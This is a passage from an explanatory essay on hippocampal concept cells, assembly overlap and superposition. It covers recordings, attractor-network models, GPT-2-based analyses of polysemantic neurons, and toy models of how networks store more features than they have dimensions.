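The associations in the 2016 and 2018 studies had all formed before the recordings, so those studies can't show that learning an association creates overlap. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, created associations while they recorded. After the usual screening, they chose three to eight pairs of pictures per session, each with a person or animal and a landmark. For each pair, they had a neuron that fired to one picture but not the other. They then cut the person out of the photograph and placed them in front of the landmark, so the patient saw, for example, Clint Eastwood at the Hollywood sign.

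The patients saw the separate pictures before, during and after learning. In between, they had to choose the right landmark for each person and later name the right person for each landmark. The experiment took 25 to 30 minutes.

A neuron in one patient's hippocampus fired at 13.1 spikes per second to a member of the patient's family and at 3.6 to the Eiffel Tower, no more than its baseline rate. The patient then saw a picture of the family member at the Eiffel Tower once. Afterward, the neuron fired at an average of 7.6 spikes per second to a picture of the tower by itself. Its response to the other landmarks fell from 5.3 to 3.8, so growing familiarity with the pictures doesn't explain the increase.

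Across 14 patients, 51 units responded to one member of a person-landmark pair before learning, and 21 of them (41%) began to respond to the other member as well. Two or three would have been expected to do so by chance. Of the 21, 14 responded to the person first and seven to the landmark first. Patients needed a median of two trials to learn a pair, and the firing rose abruptly around the trial on which they learned it.

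Learning seems to have extended the responses of neurons that already represented one of the items. Of the 562 units that responded to nothing before learning, only 12 responded to something afterwards, fewer than the 28 or so that false positives alone could have produced.

Since the task required patients to recall one item from the other, some of these new responses may have occurred because the new item reminded patients of the original one. In 8 of the 21 units, the response to the new item came later than the response to the original, as expected if the patient was being reminded. In the other 13 the delays did not differ significantly, and Ison and colleagues take this as evidence that these neurons had changed what they respond to. Some of the 13 may also have been responding to a reminder, because a real difference in delay is easy to miss with so few trials. But the 21 units still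 responded more to the new item at the end of the session than at the start (P = 0.001), and both times patients only had to say whether each picture showed a face, which did not require recall.

### Why 41% for new associations and 4% for old ones?

The 41% and the 4% are roughly comparable measures of how often a neuron that responds to one of two associated items also responds to the other. De Falco and colleagues suggest that many neurons take on an association when it is new and that only a small fraction keep it. Rey and colleagues compared their data with those of Ison and colleagues and found that a neuron's responses to the two items matched in both strength and delay for 78% of strongly associated old pairs, but for only 19% of newly learned ones. A lasting new response might therefore start out weaker or later than the original and come to match it over time.

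Nobody has observed this happening, because researchers can't follow one neuron in a patient for weeks. Part of the gap also comes from the methods. Ison and colleagues accepted weaker responses than De Falco and colleagues did, and their patients had just spent half an hour on a handful of pairs. Leaving out the eight units with a longer delay lowers the 41% to 25% (13 of 51), which is still six times the figure for old associations. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from forgetting and how much from the lower threshold.

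Thinking of two things together does not seem to be enough to cause a lasting change. In a study by Bausch and colleagues, patients repeatedly compared the same four items, and their neurons did not seem to change what they responded to. Sleep may affect which associations survive. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* links the storage of memories to concept neurons firing again during sleep. This renewed firing reflects what a person experienced but not the order of events.

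### How shared neurons could link two assemblies

*When shared concept cells support associations* (Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to find out how much overlap two assemblies need to associate their concepts, and therefore whether 4% is enough. The model is an attractor network, in which neurons excite and inhibit each other until their activity settles into one of several stable patterns, each representing a stored concept. A cue that activates part of an assembly is enough to recall the concept, because those neurons then activate the rest.

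The strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

$$w_{ij}=\frac{A}{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}(\xi_i^{\mu}-\gamma)(\xi_j^{\mu}-\gamma)$$

$N$ is the number of neurons, $P$ the number of concepts, $\gamma$ the fraction of neurons in each assembly and $A$ the overall strength of the connections. $\xi_i^{\mu}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ belongs to the assembly for concept $\mu$ and 0 if it doesn't. Gastaldi and colleagues take $\gamma$ to be about 0.23%, an estimate from recordings. With that value, a pair of neurons in the same assembly adds almost 1 to the sum, and a pair with only one member in the assembly subtracts about 0.002. Members of an assembly therefore excite each other strongly and inhibit outsiders very slightly. Each neuron adds up its inputs, and its firing rate climbs steeply once the total passes a threshold.

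*A computational framework for memory engrams* (Gastaldi and Gerstner, 2024) gives the example of a region with 200,000 neurons. Each concept's assembly contains 0.0023 × 200,000 = 460 of them. If the assemblies were chosen at random, two concepts would share 0.0023 × 460, or about one neuron. Associated concepts share 4% to 5% of their neurons, which is 18 to 23.

Suppose that Aniston's assembly is fully active and Kudrow's is not. Let 1 be the input a neuron receives when its own assembly is fully active. A neuron that belongs only to Kudrow's assembly gets input only from the neurons the two assemblies share, so with 18 shared neurons it receives about 18/460 = 0.04. In one version of the model the threshold is 0.25, so this neuron stays silent, and the network can recall Aniston without Kudrow. If the assemblies shared more than 115 neurons, a quarter of each, the input would pass the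 threshold. All of Kudrow's assembly would then fire whenever Aniston's did, and the two concepts would merge. Gastaldi and colleagues used a response curve slightly less steep than this all-or-nothing threshold, and the concepts merged at an overlap of 22%, or about 101 neurons.

Overlap still helps recall below that limit. The Kudrow neuron already has 0.04 of the 0.25 it needs, so a weaker cue can bring her to mind.

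This version of the model has no useful minimum overlap, because even two unrelated concepts can stay active together. Real brains have inhibitory neurons that limit total activity, so Gastaldi and colleagues added inhibition that grows with the number of active neurons. In their strong setting, each neuron receives inhibition equal to the number of active neurons divided by 920, and it fires if its total input is above zero. Two unrelated assemblies have about 920 active neurons between them, so the inhibition is about 1. This cancels the input each neuron receives from its own assembly, and the two can't stay active together. If they share 23 of their 460 neurons, only 897 are active and the inhibition falls to 0.975, which leaves a small surplus. Gastaldi and colleagues put the minimum overlap for this setting at 5%.

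The same arithmetic gives the maximum overlap. When only Aniston's assembly is active, the inhibition is 0.5, so a Kudrow neuron fires on its own once the two assemblies share half their neurons.

| Share of an assembly | Neurons out of 460 | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 1 | Overlap expected by chance |
| Under 1% | Under 5 | Recordings, unrelated concepts |
| 4–5% | 18–23 | Recordings, associated concepts |
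| 5% | 23 | Model's minimum with strong inhibition |
| 22% | 101 | Model's maximum without inhibition |
| 34% | 156 | Model's maximum with values from a visual area in macaques |
| 50% | 230 | Model's maximum with strong inhibition |

The recorded overlap is well below every maximum, but this is a weak test because almost any modest overlap would have fallen within such wide limits. Nobody has measured the threshold and steepness that set the maximum in the human hippocampus. The minimum is even less certain, because it drops to chance level when inhibition is weaker. When inhibition is strong, the recorded overlap only just reaches the minimum.

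### One thought leading to another

Gastaldi and colleagues also modelled a chain of thought. They made the inhibition rise and fall regularly, like the rhythms in the hippocampus, and made neurons less excitable after firing. The network then moved from one concept to another that shared neurons with it. When assemblies overlapped no more than expected by chance, the chain broke down.

Earlier models produced such chains with chance overlap, but each concept in those models used 10% of all neurons, so two random concepts shared about 10% of their assemblies. Assemblies in the medial temporal lobe are so small that two would share almost no neurons by chance, so the overlap would have to come from learning. The demonstration used an overlap of 20%, at least four times that measured in the recordings, although Gastaldi and colleagues report that 4% to 5% can also work with suitable settings.

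A small overlap can also help select the right memory. Suppose you met a friend in Barcelona with one companion and in Pisa with another. In the model, activating the friend's assembly makes you slightly more likely to recall either companion, and activating Barcelona's as well favours the one you met there. Neither overlap needs to be large enough to bring up the companion by itself.

The model also bears on whether associations or categories explain the overlap. Gastaldi and colleagues tried three ways of assigning neurons to concepts, always with 200 neurons per concept and 8 shared by each associated pair. Two of the methods built each group of related concepts from a common parent pattern, as we might expect if the neurons represented a category. The third set only the overlap between pairs. Only the third method reproduced the number of neurons that responded to several concepts in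 recordings of 4,066 neurons.

None of this shows that the brain uses shared neurons to make associations. Gastaldi and colleagues built the overlap into their network and did not model how it is learned. Gastaldi and Gerstner call the link between concept cells and strongly connected assemblies a hypothesis. A brain could also connect two concepts by strengthening the connections between their assemblies, without any shared neurons.

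Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, recorded neurons in patients who were learning where items were located. Concept cells and a separate group of location neurons in the parahippocampal cortex both fired more on trials that the patients learned successfully. This suggests that two separate groups firing together helps form a memory of a pairing, though it doesn't exclude a role for shared neurons. Testing whether shared neurons are necessary would require silencing them and seeing whether the association weakened.

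### Where might shared neurons come from?

In Ison and colleagues' experiment, a neuron represents one concept and then adds another. *On the origin of memory neurons in the human hippocampus* (2025) proposes instead that neurons begin by representing a whole episode and later become concept cells. The idea builds on *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (2023), a study of 30 participants by Kolibius, Roux and colleagues. According to the science news site Medical Xpress (2023), patients made up stories to link two or three pictures, such as a seagull, Brad Pitt and the Taj Mahal. They later saw one of the pictures and had to recall the rest. Kolibius and colleagues found neurons in the hippocampus that responded to a particular combination but not to any one element of it. These are called index neurons because they point to the episode as a whole.

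The 2025 proposal relies on excitability, or how easily a neuron fires. More excitable neurons are more likely to join a new memory, and reactivating a neuron makes it more excitable. Suppose an index neuron joins the memory of one evening spent watching *Friends*. The next time Aniston appears, part of that memory returns, the neuron becomes more excitable, and it joins the new memory too. After many such episodes, the memories may have only Aniston in common, and the neuron looks like an Aniston cell. If Kudrow was in most of them, the neuron might respond to her as well. On this reading, the response to Kudrow could be a by-product of how the neuron was recruited, whether or not it helps anyone recall her.

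The evidence on excitability is mixed. *Sparse Coding of Episodic Memory in the Human Hippocampus* reports a link between neurons' excitability during learning and the coding of individual episodes. But Rey and colleagues point out that in Ison and colleagues' data, the neurons that took on a new association had no higher baseline activity than those that didn't. If excitability determined which neurons joined a memory, and baseline firing is a fair measure of excitability, the neurons that took on the association should have had higher baseline activity.

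A more basic objection is that index neurons may be very rare or may not exist. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* describes an experiment in which the same person or place appeared in two stories, and fewer than 1% of the initially unresponsive neurons responded to a particular combination. Ison and colleagues' results also fit the proposal poorly, because a new index neuron for "family member at the Eiffel Tower" should have been one of the 562 unresponsive units, and hardly any of those changed.

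Neither result is conclusive. If each episode uses as few neurons as each concept does, an experiment with only a few episodes will usually miss the neurons involved. The MemoryIndex project, listed in the European Union's CORDIS database of research projects, aims to find out how the two types of neuron interact and whether they are causally relevant to memory.

### An optimal amount of overlap

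In their version of the associative account, Gastaldi and colleagues argue that the neurons shared by related concepts make one concept easier to recall when another is active, and that this works best within a certain range of overlap. With too little overlap the association is unreliable, and with too much the two concepts merge into one. The capacity account treats overlap only as a drawback, so it implies an upper limit but no lower one.

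Both accounts can describe the overlap with the same number. An assembly can be represented as a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron, with a coordinate of 1 for each neuron in the assembly and 0 for the rest. Two assemblies of 460 neurons that share 18 then have a cosine similarity of 18/460, or about 0.04. The capacity account treats this overlap as interference, while the associative account says it makes Kudrow easier to recall when Aniston is present. If the associative account is right, concepts whose assemblies share more neurons should be easier to recall together, until the overlap is so large that the patient can no longer think of one without the other.

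## Do hippocampal neurons also respond to unrelated things?

A session with 100 pictures can show that a neuron responds to both Aniston and Kudrow, but it can't test most of the thousands of other things the patient knows. To get a fuller answer, researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston played stories to patients. Yan and Hayden report in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2026) that a typical neuron responds to many unrelated words, and that these words are often less alike than words picked at random. They think this supports the idea that the brain uses superposition.

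### Words as patterns of firing

Yan and Hayden build on a study that Franch and colleagues, from the same laboratory, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. Ten patients listened to recorded stories while electrodes measured the firing of hippocampal neurons. According to a Russian news report, Gubailovsky's *LLM-based study shows how brain cells encode the meaning of words* (2026), the firing tracked the words' meanings even after the researchers had controlled for sound and grammar. But each word produced a pattern across the whole group of neurons, and no neuron stood for a particular word.

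The laboratory calls this a vectorial code because each word corresponds to a list of firing rates, much like the list of numbers that represents a word in a language model. With three neurons, "dog" might produce the rates (5, 1, 3), "wolf" (4, 1, 3) and "invoice" (0, 4, 1). The lists for "dog" and "wolf" are 1 apart, and those for "dog" and "invoice" are about 6 apart. These distances reflect how similar the words are in meaning, even though none of the three neurons responds only to "dog".

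A talk abstract on this work, which the University of Oxford lists as *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*, gives more findings. The firing patterns matched embeddings from models such as BERT, where a word's embedding changes with the sentence, better than those from Word2Vec, where it stays the same. Words with several meanings, like "bank", produced more varied patterns. Words very close in meaning sometimes had patterns that were unusually far apart, possibly because this makes the words harder to confuse. This fits the capacity account, in which overlap between similar things causes errors.

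### From 47 minutes of speech to 50,000 nouns

Yan and Hayden's data come from 498 neurons in 15 patients who listened to six autobiographical stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. Together, the stories last 47 minutes and contain 7,346 words, or one every 0.38 seconds on average. The analysis used only the nouns.

Yan and Hayden first ran the text through GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and took each noun's embedding from the model's 36th layer. They then reduced each embedding to 100 numbers, one for each of the directions along which the embeddings varied most.

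Next, they fitted a regression for each neuron. It gives every noun $w$ a score, and the higher the score, the more the neuron should fire:

$$s(w)=b_0+\sum_{k=1}^{100}b_k\,x_k(w)$$

Here $x_k(w)$ is the noun's $k$-th number, and the $b$s are weights that differ from neuron to neuron. Ridge regression fits the weights to the neuron's firing while keeping them small, so that a fit with many weights and little data doesn't just follow the noise. Yan and Hayden tested whether each fit predicted the firing better than a constant rate did, using words they had left out of the fitting.

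Because the score depends only on a noun's embedding, it can also be used to predict responses to nouns the patient never heard. Yan and Hayden calculated each neuron's predicted response to 50,000 nouns and placed the nouns on a flat map, with similar ones close together. A clustering program then found separate groups, or peaks, of nouns with high predicted firing. For comparison, they ran their analyses on simulated concept cells that responded to between 0.2% and 1% of words.

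### Many peaks, far apart

The simulated concept cells had narrow peaks around the concepts they preferred. The real neurons responded to a wide range of nouns and had several peaks. These peaks were more evenly spaced than expected by chance and lay in all directions from their common centre, but they did not form the hexagonal pattern of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around.

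Yan and Hayden also measured the distances between the GPT-2 embeddings of each neuron's most preferred nouns. Whether they used the top 10 nouns, the top 100 or any number in between, the preferred nouns were often further apart than randomly chosen ones. They call this overdispersion.

A separate analysis divided the activity of all the neurons into 13 modules and compared the top words in each. The words were more alike than expected by chance in one module, less alike in four, and no different from chance in eight. If each test had a false-positive rate of 5%, we would expect fewer than one false positive among the 13 modules, so chance is unlikely to explain the four with less similar words. But each module weights the whole population of neurons differently, so its top words aren't the preferred words of any one neuron.

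The modules also cut across semantic categories, and two of them drew words from six categories each. Yan and Hayden derived these categories from word embeddings, which can group "reindeer" with "North Pole" as well as with other animals. Associations between different kinds of things therefore don't fully explain the mixture, although the embeddings couldn't reflect private associations.

Neurons' preferences also changed from story to story in all 15 patients. About a quarter of the neurons showed a relation to meaning only in a model that let the preceding words change how the neuron responded to a noun. The population was more stable than individual neurons: when two stories shared a set of nouns, the distances between the nouns' firing patterns in one story correlated with those in the other at 0.21 on average, compared with zero for mismatched words. This correlation is reliable but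 weak for a result described as preserved geometry.

Yan and Hayden checked whether their method could have made neurons look broadly tuned when they weren't. This could happen because each of the 100 numbers mixes many properties of a word, and ridge regression shrinks weights without setting any to zero. They repeated the analysis with a different way of breaking up the embeddings and a regression that sets most of the less relevant weights to zero, and the results didn't change.

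### How broad is the tuning?

Yan and Hayden describe the neurons' code as dense, meaning that each neuron fires to many words. One of their measures is lifetime sparseness. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, a paper on artificial stimuli, gives a common formula:

$$S=\frac{1-\left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2\Big/\sum_i\left(r_i^2/n\right)}{1-1/n}$$

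Here $r_i$ is the neuron's average firing rate for word $i$, and $n$ is the number of words. A neuron that fires equally to every word scores 0, and one that fires to only one word scores 1. The recorded neurons averaged 0.369, with a standard deviation of 0.305, and the simulated concept cells scored much higher.

The formula counts background firing as well as strong responses. A neuron that fired once a second for 9,977 of 10,000 words and 18 times a second for the other 23 would look very selective in a picture study. Its lifetime sparseness would be only 0.38, almost the same as the average Yan and Hayden found, because the weak responses are so numerous.

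Magyar and Collins (2014) warned about this problem in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*. They noted that an older version of the measure had given values of 30% to 40%, which seem to contradict the tiny percentages from picture studies. They argued that such values may mostly reflect variation in weak responses. According to the definition in *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus*, the older scale runs in the opposite direction, so 0.369 corresponds to about 63% on it.

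Yan and Hayden's second measure, entropy, has the same weakness. It runs from 0 for a neuron that fires to a single word to 1 for a neuron that fires equally to every word. The real neurons averaged 0.91, and the imaginary neuron with 23 strong responses scores 0.99. The real neurons may well respond to far more than 23 words in 10,000, but neither measure shows that they do. The contrast with the simulated cells depends on how much background firing the simulation gave those cells.

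To check that the broad firing wasn't noise, Yan and Hayden calculated how much information each neuron's firing carried per word, and found more than in the simulated cells. This measure treats differences between average firing rates as information, so when most nouns occur only a few times, chance differences inflate the result.

Other recent recordings suggest different densities for the code, partly because they use different measures. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* finds information about five picture categories spread widely across 721 neurons from 24 patients, but it counts any neuron that contributes to the decoding. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* looks for a few unusually large spike counts among many small ones. It finds this sign of sparse coding only for items that had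 raised a neuron's firing during learning and that the patient later remembered.

### Several peaks without superposition

Even if every peak is real, the neurons may not be in superposition. A neuron whose firing depends only on how large a thing is could fire to "whale", "cathedral" and "aircraft carrier". A map that groups nouns by overall meaning puts these words far apart, among animals, buildings and ships, so the neuron has three separate peaks. Someone who hadn't thought of size would call it polysemantic. Yan and Hayden's regression likewise describes every neuron as preferring one direction in embedding space, although most of these directions won't have names as simple as "size".

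Superposition also requires more features than dimensions. The regression uses only 100 numbers per noun, so it can find at most 100 independent features. A hippocampus has far more than 100 neurons, so each of these features could have a direction at right angles to all the others, like Aniston and the Eiffel Tower in the plane.

A better test would look for interference by checking whether errors in reading out one concept increase as it overlaps more with other concepts that are present. Yan and Hayden argue that superposition suits language because its concepts are numerous and sparse. That is a good reason to expect superposition in the hippocampus, but they haven't measured interference.

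Overdispersion is harder to explain with a simple direction. The nouns at the top of a neuron's list all score high along that direction, so they should be slightly more alike than random nouns, just as large things are slightly more alike than random things. If they are less alike, something other than the direction must be making them differ.

One possibility is that the lists contain too many unusual nouns. A noun with an extreme embedding will get extreme scores from many sets of weights, and such nouns may also lie far from one another. Lists based on measured firing could have a similar bias. A noun heard once has a noisier average than one heard ten times, so rare nouns will reach the top more often.

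Random nouns are therefore a questionable baseline. A fairer comparison for each neuron would be artificial neurons with random weights, or its own firing shifted by several minutes relative to the story. If the preferred nouns of these controls were just as far apart, the overdispersion would come from the embeddings or the method. The sparse regression doesn't settle this, because it changes how the weights are fitted but still compares the preferred nouns with random ones.

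### Neighbouring words and other voices

Speech makes it difficult to tell which word a neuron is responding to. In picture studies, experimenters counted spikes for up to a second after a picture appeared. In the stories, two or three more words would have begun by then. A neuron that responds strongly to "dog" may therefore seem to respond to whatever came after "dog". These errors are unlikely to average out for a noun that occurs only once or twice.

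Words close together in a story also tend to be about the same thing. A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026) raised this as the main concern about a related preprint from the laboratory, in which Katlowitz and others reported that the hippocampal response to a word also reflects the words before it. The reviewer generally believed the results but wrote, "Convince me this isn't just temporal autocorrelation," which is the tendency of nearby points in a series to resemble each other.

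One of the reviewer's two specific complaints was that the researchers tested significance by shuffling individual words. This destroys the resemblance between neighbouring words, and a result can appear significant for that reason alone. The reviewer suggested shuffling whole blocks of words or shifting the series in time instead.

The other complaint was about cross-validation, in which researchers fit a model on some of the data and test it on the rest. If the test words are scattered through a story, each has close neighbours among the words used for fitting, so the model can do well without learning anything general about meaning. Testing the model on a whole story that wasn't used for fitting would avoid this. The reviewer also found some of the effects small. The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus* (Katlowitz,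 Belanger and colleagues, 2026).

Yan and Hayden's study uses similar recordings and the same kind of regression, so these questions apply to it too. Yan and Hayden tested their fits on held-out words, but that helps much less if those words came from random positions in the stories.

The associative account is another way to read the same data. Suppose a storyteller describes losing a ring in a hospital car park during a thunderstorm. "Ring", "hospital" and "thunderstorm" are far apart in GPT-2's embedding space, but for the listener they now belong to one episode, and a neuron that helped remember that episode might fire to all three. Its preferences would then change in the next story, as Yan and Hayden found. Checking whether a neuron's preferred nouns come from the same passages would help test this idea, though they would also do so if the neuron's firing simply drifted. The associative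 account doesn't explain overdispersion, because nouns from one scene should usually be closer in meaning than random nouns.

A neuron's preferences may also appear to change between stories simply because the stories contain different nouns. Each story has about 1,200 words, and the analysis used only the nouns, so estimates of a neuron's preferences could differ even when the neuron hasn't changed. Yan and Hayden compared random halves of one story with halves of different stories. The two halves of one story share a topic, a narrator and the same few minutes of recording. The difference between stories didn't grow with the time between them, which is evidence against slow drift in the recordings but not against effects of nouns, topic or narrator.

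The narrator may matter because some hippocampal neurons respond to sound. Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*, analysed neurons in ten patients who had listened to six podcasts. Some neurons mainly followed the loudness of the speech, and others its linguistic content. The responses to sound were earlier and briefer. A neuron that responds to emphasis could therefore seem to prefer the nouns that the narrator stressed.

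### A hundred pictures out of ten thousand concepts

Picture studies avoid most of these problems, but they sample very few of the things a person knows. Waydo and others (2006) cited an estimate that a typical adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects. Gastaldi and colleagues used a model in which a neuron responds to 0.23% of concepts. Such a neuron would respond to 23 concepts out of 10,000, but in a session with 100 randomly chosen pictures it would respond to an average of 0.23.

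Under a binomial distribution, about 79% of such neurons would respond to none of the pictures, 18% to exactly one and 2% to two or more. Nearly nine in ten of the neurons that responded to anything would therefore appear to respond to a single concept, although each responds to 23. Showing all 10,000 concepts six times each, for one second at a time, would take almost 17 hours without a break.

The experimenters chose pictures around the patient's interests, which made related pairs more likely. If the pictures had been chosen at random, the pairs that activated a neuron would be a small but fair sample of its 253 possible pairs, and pooling many neurons would show how often such pairs are related.

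The neurons also differ greatly in how many pictures they respond to. Magyar and Collins used published data from 1,194 hippocampal units, recorded while patients viewed an average of 97 pictures. They first assumed, as Waydo and others had, that every unit responds to the same fraction of pictures. The best fit was 0.26%, but it was a very poor one. They then allowed two populations with different fractions, and the best fit was 6% of units responding to 2.6% of pictures and 94% responding to only 0.1%. The expected numbers below follow from these fractions:

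| Pictures that drew a response | Units observed | Expected with one population | Expected with two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 18 |

A model with a single population predicts more units that respond to one picture than were observed, and almost none that respond to four. The two-population model fits well in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, less well in the amygdala and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex. Many units contain more than one neuron. When Magyar and Collins assumed that two-thirds of the units contained two, the estimated size of the almost silent population rose to 96% of hippocampal neurons, each responding to about 0.06% of pictures.

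By these figures, about nine in ten of the units that responded to at least two pictures came from the busy 6%. De Falco and colleagues could detect an effect of association only in neurons with two or more responses, so most of their evidence probably also comes from the busy group. If a patient knows 10,000 things, a neuron in the busy group responds to about 260 of them and a neuron in the quiet group to about 10. Picture studies have shown very little about which 10 these are or whether they are related.

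The two groups may not be different kinds of cell. Magyar and Collins point out that if the experimenters had played tunes instead of showing famous people, some of the quiet neurons might have become busy, and vice versa.

They also doubt that even the quiet neurons have one concept each. A picture may activate several concepts, including memories it brings to mind, so they relate the fraction of pictures that drive a neuron to three other numbers:

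$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{\text{concepts activated by a picture}\times\text{concepts per neuron}}{\text{total concepts}}$$

With 10,000 concepts and a sparsity of 0.1%, the number of concepts per neuron multiplied by the number of concepts each picture activates must equal 10. A neuron could have a single concept only if every picture activated ten concepts. Magyar and Collins think the total number of concepts is in the hundreds of thousands or millions if it includes memories of individual events. In that case, even 0.1% is far too high for one concept per neuron.

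### Associated more than chance, but mostly unrelated

The response rates in the picture sessions were 4% for strong associates and 1% for weak ones. At those rates, a neuron can favour associated things and still respond mostly to others. If a patient knows 10,000 things, 50 of them strongly associated with Aniston, a neuron that responds to Aniston would also respond to about two of the 50 and about 100 of the rest. Even if the rate for the rest were 0.23%, it would respond to about 23 of them.

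We would therefore not expect most of a neuron's preferred words to be related, so Yan and Hayden's finding of many unrelated words is compatible with the association effect. The two results disagree on whether the preferred words are closer together or further apart than expected by chance. A list with two extra associates should be slightly less varied than a random list, but Yan and Hayden report more variety. Both results could still be correct, because Yan and Hayden measure distance between embeddings rather than association.

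### One continuum?

Yan and Hayden don't think their results refute the existence of concept cells. They suggest that concept cells and polysemantic neurons lie on a continuum. They argue that separate pictures without context favour a code in which particular neurons are devoted to particular concepts, while natural speech favours polysemantic neurons because it brings in thousands of concepts quickly.

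This could mean that a neuron responds differently when the task changes, or that the hippocampus contains both selective and broadly tuned neurons and each method picks up different ones. The difference could also come from the analysis alone. A neuron with a few strong responses and many weak ones will look selective if researchers count only responses five standard deviations above baseline, and broadly tuned if they fit a regression to all its spikes.

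Some evidence counts against the idea that a neuron's responses change with the task. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, 97% of the neurons that responded to a person or place did so regardless of which of two stories the patient was learning, and their responses were consistent with their responses to pictures. Dijksterhuis and colleagues found hippocampal neurons that responded selectively to a particular noun while patients read sentences. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* describes neurons in the prefrontal cortex that responded selectively to specific word meanings during natural speech, though their activity depended on the sentence.

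In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) also found that separate groups of neurons work together to support memory for an item in its context. If one group represents the item and another the context, the first group can respond to the same items in every story. But these experiments used material chosen in advance, so they could easily have missed a neuron's responses to unrelated words.

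To test the continuum, researchers would need to record the same neurons in both kinds of session. They could first present the usual pictures and a set of stories, then use a regression on the stories to predict which nouns each neuron responds to. For a neuron that responds to Aniston, the regression might predict strong responses to "anchor" and "vinegar" and none to "ladder". In a second session, the researchers would present all four items 20 or 30 times each, as pictures, as single spoken words and in new stories with a different narrator. They would vary the neighbouring words and use the same response threshold throughout.

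If the difference comes from the task, the neuron should respond to "anchor" in the stories but not when the word or picture appears alone. If there are two kinds of neuron, those that were selective for pictures should stay selective in the stories, while others should respond to several unrelated things in both pictures and stories. If the difference comes from the method, "anchor" should produce the same weak response in every format, well below the response to Aniston. And if "anchor" and "vinegar" produce no stronger a response than "ladder" in any format, the peaks in the regression probably did not reflect real preferences.

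## Which concepts should share a neuron if space is short?

The capacity account comes largely from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues trained small artificial networks. They invented the features and chose how many dimensions each network had for them, so they could easily list the features and measure how much performance suffered when two of them overlapped. Nobody can do either for the concepts in a patient's hippocampus.

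### The toy model

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Column $w_i$ of the weight matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The same weights compress the list and rebuild it, and $b$ holds one constant per feature. For a single feature, the output is

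$$x'_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j+b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is interference from the other features. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

Storing one more feature removes the error caused by leaving it out, but adds interference if its direction overlaps with others. Without the ReLU, the interference always outweighs the benefit once all $m$ dimensions are used, so the best network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the network does the same when features are common, but stores more than $m$ of them when they are rare. Given two dimensions and five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

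Rarity matters because the ReLU can remove interference when only one feature is present. Any feature whose direction points partly the opposite way then gets a negative reading, which the ReLU correctly turns into zero because that feature is absent. A slightly negative $b$ also removes small positive readings, though it weakens the true signals too. Most of the remaining error comes from inputs with two or more features present, which are uncommon when features are rare.

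### Two concepts and one neuron

The smallest case has two concepts, one neuron and no constant $b$. Each concept is present (1) with probability $p$ and absent (0) otherwise. If the neuron stores only the first concept, the output for the second is always 0, which is wrong by 1 whenever the second is present. The average squared error is therefore $p$.

The alternative is to store the concepts in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1. The neuron then holds the difference between them, and the network reads the first concept from positive values and the second from negative ones:

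| Concepts present | Neuron | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

Only the last row, where both concepts are present, contains an error. Shi and colleagues work through independent concepts, which are both present with probability $p^2$, giving an expected error of $2p^2$. For $p=0.01$, dropping a concept gives an expected error of 0.01, while storing the two as opposites gives 0.0002, which is fifty times smaller. The advantage disappears at $p=\tfrac12$.

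Now let $q$ be the chance that the second concept is present when the first is. Both are then present with probability $pq$, and opposite storage costs $2pq$. This is less than $p$ only if $q$ is below one half. At $q=0.6$ the cost is 0.012, so dropping one concept would be better. (Storing both in the same direction is a further option, and it suits pairs that usually occur together.)

If a network drops one of two concepts, it would drop the rarer one, so whether they should share a neuron depends on how often the rarer concept appears with the more common one. In the earlier web-page example, 0.2% of pages mention Kudrow and 0.128% mention both her and Aniston. Dropping Kudrow gives an error of 0.002, which is less than the 0.00256 from storing the two women in opposite directions. If the names had been spread across pages at random, opposite storage would give an error of only 0.00004.

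The threshold also depends on how important each concept is. If errors on the second concept count only a tenth as much as errors on the first, dropping it gives a loss of $0.1p$ and storing it opposite the first gives a loss of $1.1pq$, so sharing is better only if $q$ is below about 9%. Elhage and colleagues varied both importance and sparsity in networks with two features and one dimension. They found sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, storing it opposite the other one, and giving it the whole dimension.

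### Who should share with whom?

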